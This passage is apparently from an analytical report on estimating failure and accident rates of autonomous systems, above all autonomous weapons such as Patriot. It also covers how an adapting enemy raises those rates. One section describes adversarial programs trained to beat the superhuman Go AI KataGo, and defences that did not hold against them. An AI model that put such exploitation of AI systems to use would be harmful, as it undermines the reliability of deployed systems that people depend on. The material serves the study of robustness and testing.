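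Published speed-ups vary widely. Matthew O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and colleagues reported in 2018 that their method evaluated a highway driving system 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous encounters and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Speed-ups of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles to between 88,000 and 8.8 million. The studies used different test problems and baselines, and the speed-up is larger when the target event is rarer, so neither range applies to simulation in general.

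Other methods look for failures without estimating a rate. Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 2015. Engineers can repair what the search finds, but finding many failures does not show how often any of them would happen in use.

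A corrected rate is accurate only if p(d) is, and engineers usually estimate p(d) from past traffic. That estimate will be wrong in a new city or when an enemy chooses the demands. If the simulator cannot produce a demand, the sum omits that demand's term and the estimated failure rate is too low. More runs will make the rate look more precise without correcting this error.

Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out the faulty sensor and the alarms it set off. A simulator that modeled only one robotaxi at a dark traffic light would have missed the San Francisco blockage, which happened only because many cars needed the same remote staff at once. A search algorithm could have run for years on either simulator without finding the failure.

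Developers can measure part of this gap by checking whether the simulator, as it stood the day before each failure on the road, could have produced that failure. If it could not have produced three of the last ten, they should expect it to miss a similar share of future failures, though an estimate from only ten incidents is very uncertain.

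## Accidents with autonomous weapons

Weapons that attack without a person approving each shot have existed since the Second World War. Armed forces publish far less about how often they fire these weapons than Waymo publishes about its mileage, so outsiders can calculate only a handful of accident rates, most of them for faults that engineers already understood.

### Weapons already in service

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself once someone activates it. People set the targeting criteria but don't pick the individual targets. Several weapons in service meet that definition or come close.

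| Weapon | What people decide | What the weapon does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | When to fire, and in which direction | Steers towards a sound or echo, which may come from the wrong ship |
| Patriot air-defence system in automatic mode | Which mode to use, and whether to stop an engagement | Classifies objects on its radar and fires at them |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Which area to search | Circles for more than two and a half hours and dives onto a radar |

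Some attack drones may belong in the table too. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, but the panel did not establish that any had killed anyone that way.

HARM, an American missile, steers itself toward radars. Scharre classes it as semi-autonomous because it flies for only about four and a half minutes and pilots have to fire it at a known or likely radar. An operator must approve each engagement when the Patriot system is in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

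The most feared failure of autonomous weapons is an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack. If the victim is on the operators' own side, the attack is called fratricide.

### Torpedoes, bomblets and drones

The oldest usable failure rates come from weapons and aircraft that did not choose their own targets. These rates show how large a share of failures can be mechanical.

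| System | Event | Rate | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine torpedoes, 1941–45 | Torpedo sank the submarine that fired it | 2 in about 14,700 firings, or 1 in 7,400 | Steering fault |
| Israeli M85 bomblets, Lebanon, 2006 | Bomblet failed to explode | About 10%, compared with about 1% in tests | Fuze fault |
| US Predator drones, up to about 2002 | Serious mishap, usually the loss of the aircraft | About 32 per 100,000 flight hours | Mixed |

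In 1944, the submarines USS Tullibee and USS Tang each sank after one of their own non-homing torpedoes circled back and hit them. A gyroscope should have kept each torpedo on a set course. With only two known cases, the true rate of such sinkings could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,000 firings to one in 61,000. The cause of these two is known because ten men survived. There may have been others, since the US Navy lost 52 submarines in the war, some with no survivors and no known cause.

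An acoustic homing torpedo can also home in on the noise of the submarine that fired it. The German navy anticipated this failure and ordered crews who fired the T5, an acoustic torpedo introduced in 1943, to dive and stay quiet afterwards.

Bomblets that fail to explode can kill civilians years later, so the M85 had a self-destruct fuze. The designers knew some fuzes would fail but misjudged how many would fail in real use, where the ground, as in Lebanese orchards, is often softer and less even than on a test range. The figures in the table come from a 2007 analysis by King, Dullum and Østern.

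The Pentagon's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Reliability Study* (2003) attributed 37% of failures in US military drones to power and propulsion, 26% to flight controls, 17% to people and 11% to communications. Engine failures are usually mechanical, but the flight-control category does not separate worn parts from unforeseen software faults. Because people flew these drones remotely, the figures are of little use for estimating how often an autonomous drone would attack the wrong target.

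### The Patriot timing error of 1991

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, traces the failure to how the computer kept time.

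1. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment someone switched the system on.
2. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer kept only 24 bits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every tick.
3. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds.
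4. The radar looked for the Scud only inside a "range gate", the region where the computer expected it to be. The error had moved the gate by 687 metres, so the Scud fell outside it and the system ignored it.

The error would have mattered less if every calculation had used the same inaccurate time. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the program, so the errors no longer cancelled out.

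On 11 February, two weeks before the Scud attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target at 50%, which implies a limit of about 20 hours, but officials did not work this out. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. When the Scud arrived, the Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours. The new software reached it the next day. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

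The warning came from Israel because Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders but did not use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly.

The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and to move every few hours, and the error would hardly have mattered in that role. In Saudi Arabia, however, the batteries stayed in one place for days. By the time of the attack, the failure belonged in the third grade of surprise, conceived but dismissed, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery that long. The failure would not appear in a count of unintended engagements, although it killed far more people than Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 2003.

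### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where mistaken identity is more likely, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it against Scuds in 1991 because those engagements are too fast for a person to approve each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. He urged caution in 1992, without success.

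The first shootdown happened over Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several weaknesses combined to cause it. A British Tornado was descending towards its base when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered every anti-radiation missile available worldwide.

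The Tornado should have answered an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that gave the airmen no warning. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes into the Patriot battery, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

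American and British investigators emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official American news story, reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF equipment. The British board agreed that the equipment was faulty and that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. But five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned Patriot, including the crew's rules.

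Commanders then put Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile launched, but they kept the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, a battalion's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher can fire without a further order, and the first one available did. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators could not explain why the missile struck that aircraft, although its seeker may have locked on to whatever was nearby.

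The precaution introduced after the first accident therefore helped to cause the second, because it gave an order to get ready the effect of an order to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight, and Hawley considers this recommendation an example of hindsight bias.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. That training suits a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to question the software, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq. Human approval was a weak safeguard for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had little information beyond the computer's classification and the missing reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal.

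The Army had warning of some of these failures. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and that it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Ding (2024) adds in *Machine Failing* that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected this nor covered it in operators' training. The crew that encountered this failure had not anticipated it, although the testers had. The false track on 2 April is a better candidate for an unanticipated failure.

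### Four rates from two accidents

The Defense Science Board's figures support very different accident rates, depending on the measure of exposure.

| Exposure | Amount | Rate for two shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 (nine missiles and two friendly aircraft) | 18% |
| Days of deployment, added up across units | About 1,800 (60 units for 30 days) | 1 per 900 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 per 20,500 |
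| Occasions when a Patriot unit could observe a friendly aircraft | "In the millions" | At most about 2 per million |

Two of the 11 targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable, according to Scharre. That rate fairly describes what happened when Patriot fired, but it depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had engaged 900 enemy missiles instead of nine and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the rate would have been 0.2%, but the same number of people would have died. The rate per flight is more useful to pilots, and to planners who want to know what would happen with twice as many aircraft flying.

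All these rates are imprecise. With two cases in 11, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. Ding gives 25%, or three in 12, by including an incident in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery's radar after it locked on to the aircraft. That incident was fratricide, but not a Patriot engagement.

It is also unclear how much of this record reflects autonomous operation. Scharre says the battery that hit the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, with a person approving the shot, so only the F/A-18 was hit in automatic mode. The public summary does not give the number of automatic engagements among the nine successful ones, so nobody can use it to calculate a separate rate for automatic mode.

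### Damage potential

An accident rate leaves out how much harm each failure does. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. At its simplest, this is the hazard of the task multiplied by the time until someone can intervene. For weapons, Scharre also considers how fast they fire, how much ammunition they carry and how far they can travel.

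He compares four weapons that attack radars, assuming that each has the same targeting flaw. Two of them are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Time it can spend searching | Wrong targets before someone can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | One at most |
| Harpy loitering munition | More than 2.5 hours | One at most, but it is likelier to find one |
| Drone that needs approval for each shot (hypothetical) | Hours | Probably one |
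| Drone that needs no approval (hypothetical) | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Identical autonomous weapons, like robotaxis, share their software, so a single flaw could make a whole fleet fail in the same way. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

Suppose an air force sends out 100 drones a day, each with six missiles. If a person approves every shot, a drone hits one wrong target in every 1,000 missions before the operator notices the problem and stops. That makes about 37 wrong attacks a year. If the drones need no approval, they work perfectly except on one day in ten years, when a shared fault makes all 100 fire every missile at wrong targets. The autonomous drones fail on only one mission in 3,650. Yet they make 600 wrong attacks in ten years, all on the same day, compared with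 about 365 for the supervised drones.

Scharre's argument depends on people making independent mistakes, but Patriot crews had the same training and saw the same kind of display. If every crew learns to trust the computer, they will all repeat its errors. UNIDIR also doubts that pairing people with machines is enough to prevent accidents, because automation can make it hard for operators to understand what the system is doing.

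Human control still has value after the first failure. When commanders learned of the Tornado's loss, they changed how every Patriot battery operated. Their change was a poor one, but a program would have kept operating as before.

### Whether soldiers would do worse

Some researchers expect autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that they could reduce civilian casualties, partly because a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself and doesn't act out of fear or anger. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control.

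The case of the USS Vincennes supports Arkin. In July 1988 the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Ding, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacker. A weapon that acted on the altitude data would not have made that particular mistake. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air-defence systems, also examines the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020.

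Human operators have also caught errors made by machines. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. His reasoning relied on knowledge about American intentions that the system did not have. The system's satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

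Such cases cannot show whether people or autonomous weapons make more mistakes. A fair comparison would cover the same mix of situations for both, as Waymo tries to do when it compares its cars with local drivers. Nobody has published such a comparison for weapons. The human error rate is also hard to estimate. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, but the share is high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans.

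Arkin's claim is about the average number of mistakes, while Scharre worries mainly about how bad the worst day could be. Both could be right, as the example of the 100 drones shows. A military that wanted fewer mistakes on average would still need a way to stop the whole fleet.

### Ding's case for blaming software acquisition

Ding argues that the way the military buys software, often decades before an accident, explains more than existing theories do, because those theories focus on causes too late in a system's history. In normal-accident theory, accidents result from complexity, while high-reliability researchers study how organisations operate the equipment they have.

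Systems are usually developed under the "waterfall" model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users first try it near the end. By then, changes are expensive. Confusing displays go uncorrected, and nobody learns how crews will really use the equipment. Even known faults may remain because fixing them would mean redesigning the system.

The Aegis display is Ding's most persuasive example. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked for the contractor in the 1970s, wanted it to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings themselves, even in battle. The Vincennes crew made an error that this indicator was meant to prevent.

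The other accident Ding discusses is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The ship had a new touch-screen steering system, and the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists about the design. Ding contrasts this with the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force team had developed it with frequent feedback from users, and when the number of flights strained the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

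The 1991 timing error also supports Ding's argument, because the Army's software office did not know how long crews were running their batteries. The loss of the Tornado supports it too, since testers had already found the main weaknesses. Complexity better explains the F/A-18 accident, as Ding partly concedes, because radars interacted unexpectedly.

The general theory that early feedback lowers the accident rate has less support. Ding chose three cases in which something had gone badly wrong, but the waterfall model was the military's normal way to buy software, so it must also have produced plenty of systems without notable accidents. The only success was not a weapon, and the operation lasted 17 days. Testing the theory would require comparing many systems developed with and without early feedback, over similar amounts of use.

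### Drone boats and missing records

Drone boats failed during US Navy tests off California in 2025 with no enemy involved. In August, Reuters reported that a software fault had stalled one boat and that another had run into it and over its deck. In a separate incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that more than a dozen drone boats had stopped responding during an exercise in May and had gone idle as a safety measure, leaving sailors to tow them in.

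The boats that went idle together are a small, harmless example of the shared failure Scharre describes. None of these reports includes the number of hours or trips without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Secrecy affects both the accident counts and the usage figures needed to calculate an accident rate. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report and kept the full version classified. Hawley's accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991 are anecdotal. Armed forces can hardly conceal the loss of an ally's aircraft, but a missile strike on the wrong truck in enemy territory may never be recorded. Leaving out such accidents makes published rates too low. Armed forces also rarely publish how many times a weapon was fired or how long it spent searching, and leaving out firings could make the rates too high.

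Even the published investigations cover crews in more detail than designers. Ding found that the 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. The report describes the crew's mistakes minute by minute but not whether the designers had considered that a crew might misread the altitude.

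## How an adapting enemy changes a failure rate

As far as the published investigations show, Iraq did nothing to cause either of the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. Both resulted from existing weaknesses. An enemy who knew of those weaknesses could have tried to make such shootdowns more common, and the accident rates from 2003 do not account for that possibility.

A test measures how often a weapon fails under one operational profile, the mix of situations the testers chose or happened to meet. In war, the enemy chooses some of the situations the weapon meets.

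### Two failure probabilities in one rate

Suppose that the enemy shapes a fraction a of the demands on a weapon and leaves the rest as they were in testing. If P(d) is the probability of demand d in testing, and E(d) is its probability among the demands that the enemy shapes, the wartime profile is

(1 − a) × P(d) + a × E(d)

To get the failure rate, multiply this by f(d), the chance that the weapon fails on demand d, and add up the results for every demand. The first part comes to (1 − a) times the ordinary failure probability, p. The second comes to a times q, the failure probability on the demands that the enemy shapes. So

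failure rate = (1 − a)p + aq

A hypothetical weapon fails on one in 100,000 ordinary demands. The enemy shapes one in 100 of all demands, and the weapon fails on half of those.

| | Ordinary failures per million demands | Failures on demands the enemy shapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enemy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| a = 1%, q = 50% | 9.9 | 5,000 | 5,010 |
| The same, with p ten times lower | 1 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
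| The same, with q ten times lower | 9.9 | 500 | 510 |

Suppose a weapon fails 10 times per million demands in ordinary use, and an enemy can shape 1% of demands so that each has a 50% chance of causing a failure. The weapon then fails about 5,010 times per million demands, roughly 500 times the original rate. Making it ten times more reliable in ordinary use would prevent only nine of those failures, or 0.2%. The enemy could double the original rate by shaping just one demand in 50,000.

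The failure rate in ordinary use, p, is a poor guide to q, the failure rate when an enemy is trying to cause the failure. A weapon might fail only when a target appears at one particular angle in one particular light. If that combination occurs once in 100,000 ordinary uses, p is one in 100,000, but q is 100% against an enemy who can produce it at will. By the rule of three, 300,000 ordinary trials without a failure would support the claim that p is at most one in 100,000, but q could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

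An enemy also makes a heavy tail of rare hazards more dangerous. If a weapon has 10,000 such hazards, its engineers must find most of them to make it safe, but the enemy needs to find only one that they missed.

### Misses and accidents

A missile that flies off into an empty sea has failed, but it has not caused an accident. To get an accident rate, multiply each term by the share of failures that harm the wrong people. Call that share h for ordinary failures and k for those on demands the enemy shapes:

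accident rate = (1 − a)ph + aqk

Suppose that one ordinary failure in ten harms the wrong people, so that the weapon causes one accident per million demands when it has no enemy. The enemy from the table raises the failure rate 500-fold, and the number of accidents then depends almost entirely on k. If k is also 10%, there are 501 accidents per million demands. If k is 1%, there are 51, and if it is 0.01%, there are 1.5.

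Counting only accidents also leaves out deaths like those at Dhahran, where Patriot did not engage an incoming missile. A designer can lower k by making a weapon hold its fire whenever its assessment of a target is uncertain, but an enemy who learns this can try to create that uncertainty.

### Learning and patching

The value of q changes during a war. It rises as the enemy finds out what works and falls when engineers repair the weapon.

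Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each software update resets q to zero and the enemy then raises it by five percentage points a week. If updates come every ten weeks, q reaches 50% before each one and averages 25%, which gives 2,510 failures per million demands. If they come every two weeks, q reaches only 10% and averages 5%, which gives 510. Updating five times as often cuts failures by about 80%, far more than a tenfold cut in p would.

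This assumes that every update makes everything the enemy has learned useless. Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses did not end the problem, even though nobody was trying to defeat it. A hurried update can also introduce new faults, because engineers can test less in two weeks than in ten.

The enemy may also keep a discovery secret until it matters most. The weapon's record would then look excellent for months, and q would jump on the first day of an offensive. Every copy with the same software would be vulnerable that day, so the average from the earlier months would be a very poor forecast of q.

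### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides unusually clean evidence that a system can have both a low p and a high q. KataGo is a free Go program that plays better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

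The attacking programs won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well themselves. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and it was simple enough for human experts to learn. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that one of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

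Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted after KataGo had trained against their attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, some of them from Wang's team, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Version of KataGo or replacement program | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo without a special defence | Over 97% |
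| KataGo trained on positions taken from the known attack | 91% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| New program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

The attackers and settings differed, so the table does not rank the defences. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original attack, so the defences handled particular examples without removing the general weakness. It is unclear whether later versions of KataGo still have it.

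These results suggest that it is optimistic to assume q returns to zero after each update, but they do not provide a value of q for weapons. The attacking programs could practise against a copy of KataGo for as many games as they needed, and they always knew who had won. An army cannot rehearse against an enemy's missile millions of times. On the other hand, a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon. The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and the program can generate as much practice as its developers can afford, whereas a weapon's designers have to allow for weather, damaged sensors and objects they have never seen.

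### Searching for failures on purpose

Developers can search for a system's failures before an enemy does. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with a deliberate search on two simulated tasks, driving a car and controlling a humanoid body. The researchers used the failures of earlier, weaker versions of each program to predict which situations would make the final version fail, then concentrated their tests on those situations.

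The deliberate search found catastrophic failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. Random testing could miss them entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing as the original training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* warns that standard testing "can create a false sense of safety".

The researchers could still estimate the ordinary failure rate, p, because they corrected for having chosen difficult situations, as in importance sampling. The corrected rate is the right estimate of p, but it doesn't show what an enemy could do. In the lane-change simulation described earlier, the corrected rate was one crash per million lane changes. An enemy who could create a dangerously short gap every time could make the car crash in 10% of lane changes, a rate 100,000 times higher.

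A developer could therefore report both numbers from the same runs. The second number is only a lower limit on what an enemy could achieve, because the enemy may know of a worse situation or one the simulator cannot produce.

### What the enemy can reach, know and gain

The 1% and 50% in the example are guesses, and there are reasons to think that each could be too high or too low.

The share of demands that an enemy can shape depends on where the weapon works. A loitering munition that searches enemy territory for radars mostly detects what the enemy has put there, so 1% may be far too low. A weapon that guards a base against missiles detects many friendly aircraft whose behaviour the enemy can influence only indirectly. The two terms of the formula are not fully separate, because an enemy who forces pilots to fly lower or crews to react faster also changes p.

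To raise q, an enemy has to know what makes the weapon fail. Someone who sees a missile miss may not know why. Capturing a weapon would help, and the Go results suggest that practising on a similar system might too, since the attack also worked on programs it had not been developed against. Secrecy would then protect a weapon only until the enemy found a similar enough system to practise on.

Cost limits *a* more than it limits *q*. An enemy will not spend more on a deception than it expects to save by it, so it will concentrate on the most valuable targets and the most important days. Frequent use of a trick also gives the defenders more examples to use in working out a fix. A small *a* with a high *q*, concentrated at the worst moments, is therefore more plausible than a steady 1%.

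The weakest assumption is that the enemy wants accidents. Usually it wants the weapon to miss, and any harm to bystanders is incidental. A diverted missile may also hit the enemy's own people. But accidents can have military value. The standby order after the Tornado's loss slowed Patriot's response to real missiles. An enemy who could provoke such a precaution would benefit, and might also benefit from quarrels between allies or outrage over civilian deaths. Neither the Go experiments nor the formula shows how often an enemy would consider accidents worth causing, so k is the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

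### Scharre on competitive environments

Scharre argues that an opponent makes the accidents Perrow called "normal" more likely. In war, an opponent hides information and leaves little time to decide, whereas everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely. The opponent can also break into a system's software, feed it false data or exploit its predictable reactions, a tactic Scharre calls "behavioral hacking".

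According to Scharre, operators keep control of an autonomous system partly by being able to predict what it will do. An enemy who can make the same prediction can exploit the system. Designers could make a weapon's behaviour less regular, which would make it harder to exploit but also harder for its own side to use safely.

Scharre's main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost almost 10% of its value within minutes. The first official investigation blamed an automated sale, which took 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, and the way high-speed trading programs reacted to it. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with using trading programs to manipulate the market. He later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, which misled other traders and their programs. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed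 to the crash, so the episode is better evidence that trading programs can interact badly than that his deception caused the crash.

Stock exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. On one day in August 2015, they halted trading more than 1,000 times. As Scharre points out, nobody can call a halt for both sides in a war, so each military has to build its own mechanism for stopping its weapons. An enemy could try to trigger that mechanism too. A drone fleet that shuts down whenever it detects a fault causes fewer accidents but is also easy to disable.

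Scharre thinks people offer some protection because they can refuse an order that makes no sense, such as an instruction to attack their own base. That protection depends on what they know that the weapon doesn't. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such information, so an enemy who could fool the computer would probably have fooled the crew as well. Human approval lowers q most when the person can check the target in a way the enemy has not also corrupted.

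### Can analysts put a probability on an enemy's choice?

The formula treats a and q as independent of anyone's choices, like the chance of rain. Specialists in terrorism risk have debated since the 2000s whether this makes sense when an enemy's choices can affect them.

The argument began over a US government assessment of bioterrorism completed in 2006. The assessment used an event tree, a standard method for studying reactor accidents. An event tree starts from a first event and branches into everything that could follow, with a probability on each branch. In this tree, some of the branches were terrorists' decisions, such as which disease agent to use and which target to attack.

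In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a US National Research Council committee reviewed the method and concluded that event trees alone could not adequately model intelligent adversaries, who choose their actions to achieve a goal. It advised the government not to rely on the 2006 assessment.

Fixed probabilities can mislead when an enemy adapts. Suppose an enemy tries to defeat a weapon with trick A in 80% of its attempts and trick B in the other 20%. Each trick works half the time, so the weapon's failure rate, q, is 50%. Engineers then make the weapon immune to A. An analyst who assumes the enemy will keep the same 80/20 split will calculate that q has fallen to 10%. But the enemy soon notices that A no longer works and uses B every time, which returns q to 50%.

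Defenders of probabilistic methods could answer that the analyst should have changed the probabilities after the repair. Planners are uncertain about what an enemy will choose, and probability is the usual way to express uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues took a moderate position, arguing that terrorism risk analysis was too new for any single method to be enough.

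Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox raise a deeper objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Attackers investigate their options before they choose, so they may know things the defender's experts don't. Even unbiased, well-calibrated expert estimates can then be a bad basis for decisions. In the example, engineers might reasonably give trick B a 50% chance of working, while an enemy who has tested it on a captured weapon knows whether it works. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work across a range of possible attacker beliefs instead of optimising for one set of probabilities.

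Analysts can instead use game theory to work out what each side should do given what the other might do. In the usual models, however, each side knows a great deal about the other's aims and options. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a compromise, adversarial risk analysis, in 2009. Analysts describe the decision as they think the enemy sees it and assign probabilities to the aims and beliefs the enemy might have. They draw one set of aims and beliefs at random, calculate the enemy's best choice, and repeat this many times. The proportion of draws in which the enemy chooses trick B is their estimate of the probability of B. If engineers repair the weapon, the analysts run the calculation again.

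Analysts using this method would have caught the switch from A to B. They must still guess the enemy's aims, and because the enemy is also guessing the defender's, they have to decide how many rounds of "they think that we think" to include. They also can't include a trick that nobody on the defending side has imagined.

Brown and Cox's argument is stronger where the enemy can test its options in secret, which is likely for a weapon that it can capture or watch. A single combined failure rate is then more misleading than useful. It makes more sense to report p, which ordinary testing can measure, separately from the highest q that a team of skilled attackers has achieved, along with how much time the team had and how much it knew. Planners can then try several values of a.

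### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023). Scharre led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version (CNAS, 2023). That version already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The current directive requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers must look at q as well as p in the formula. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data, which should shorten the time the enemy has to exploit a discovery. After each software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The directive therefore requires repairs to be both fast and careful,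 but it doesn't specify how to trade speed against care.

The US Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. A modified version needs new approval if the countermeasures the department expects from an enemy differ substantially from those in the earlier review. If the enemy changes its tactics but the weapon stays the same, the department relies instead on monitoring to show when more testing is necessary.

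Weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or mass attacks are exempt from the senior review if operators supervise them and they target equipment, not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that description. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, but senior officials need not ask how an enemy might exploit them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

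The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This sensibly allows different standards for different weapons, but an outsider cannot tell whether a weapon with a q of 5% would pass.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was overdue in early December, when the latest publicly available version was still the one from January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision. Yearly reviews may keep up with changes in technology, but an enemy can change tactics within weeks, so the monitoring between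 reviews matters more.

Some evidence suggests that this monitoring is uncertain. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, and it takes its definition of "robust AI" from that plan. The GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts.

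The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after it entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, not all the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a weapon in service, the first sign that an enemy has learned to defeat it may be a series of failures in battle.

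## Jamming, spoofing and decoys in war

Jamming blocks a signal that a weapon needs, usually by drowning it out. Spoofing imitates the signal, so the weapon accepts false information and may not detect anything wrong. A decoy is a false target. An enemy can use all three to influence the situations a weapon encounters. For a few wars, there are figures on how much worse weapons performed under these conditions.

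Nearly all of the figures measure lost effectiveness, such as shells that miss. Accidents are much harder to find in the records. Gun crews want to know whether they hit the target, but they have less reason to find out where a stray shell landed.

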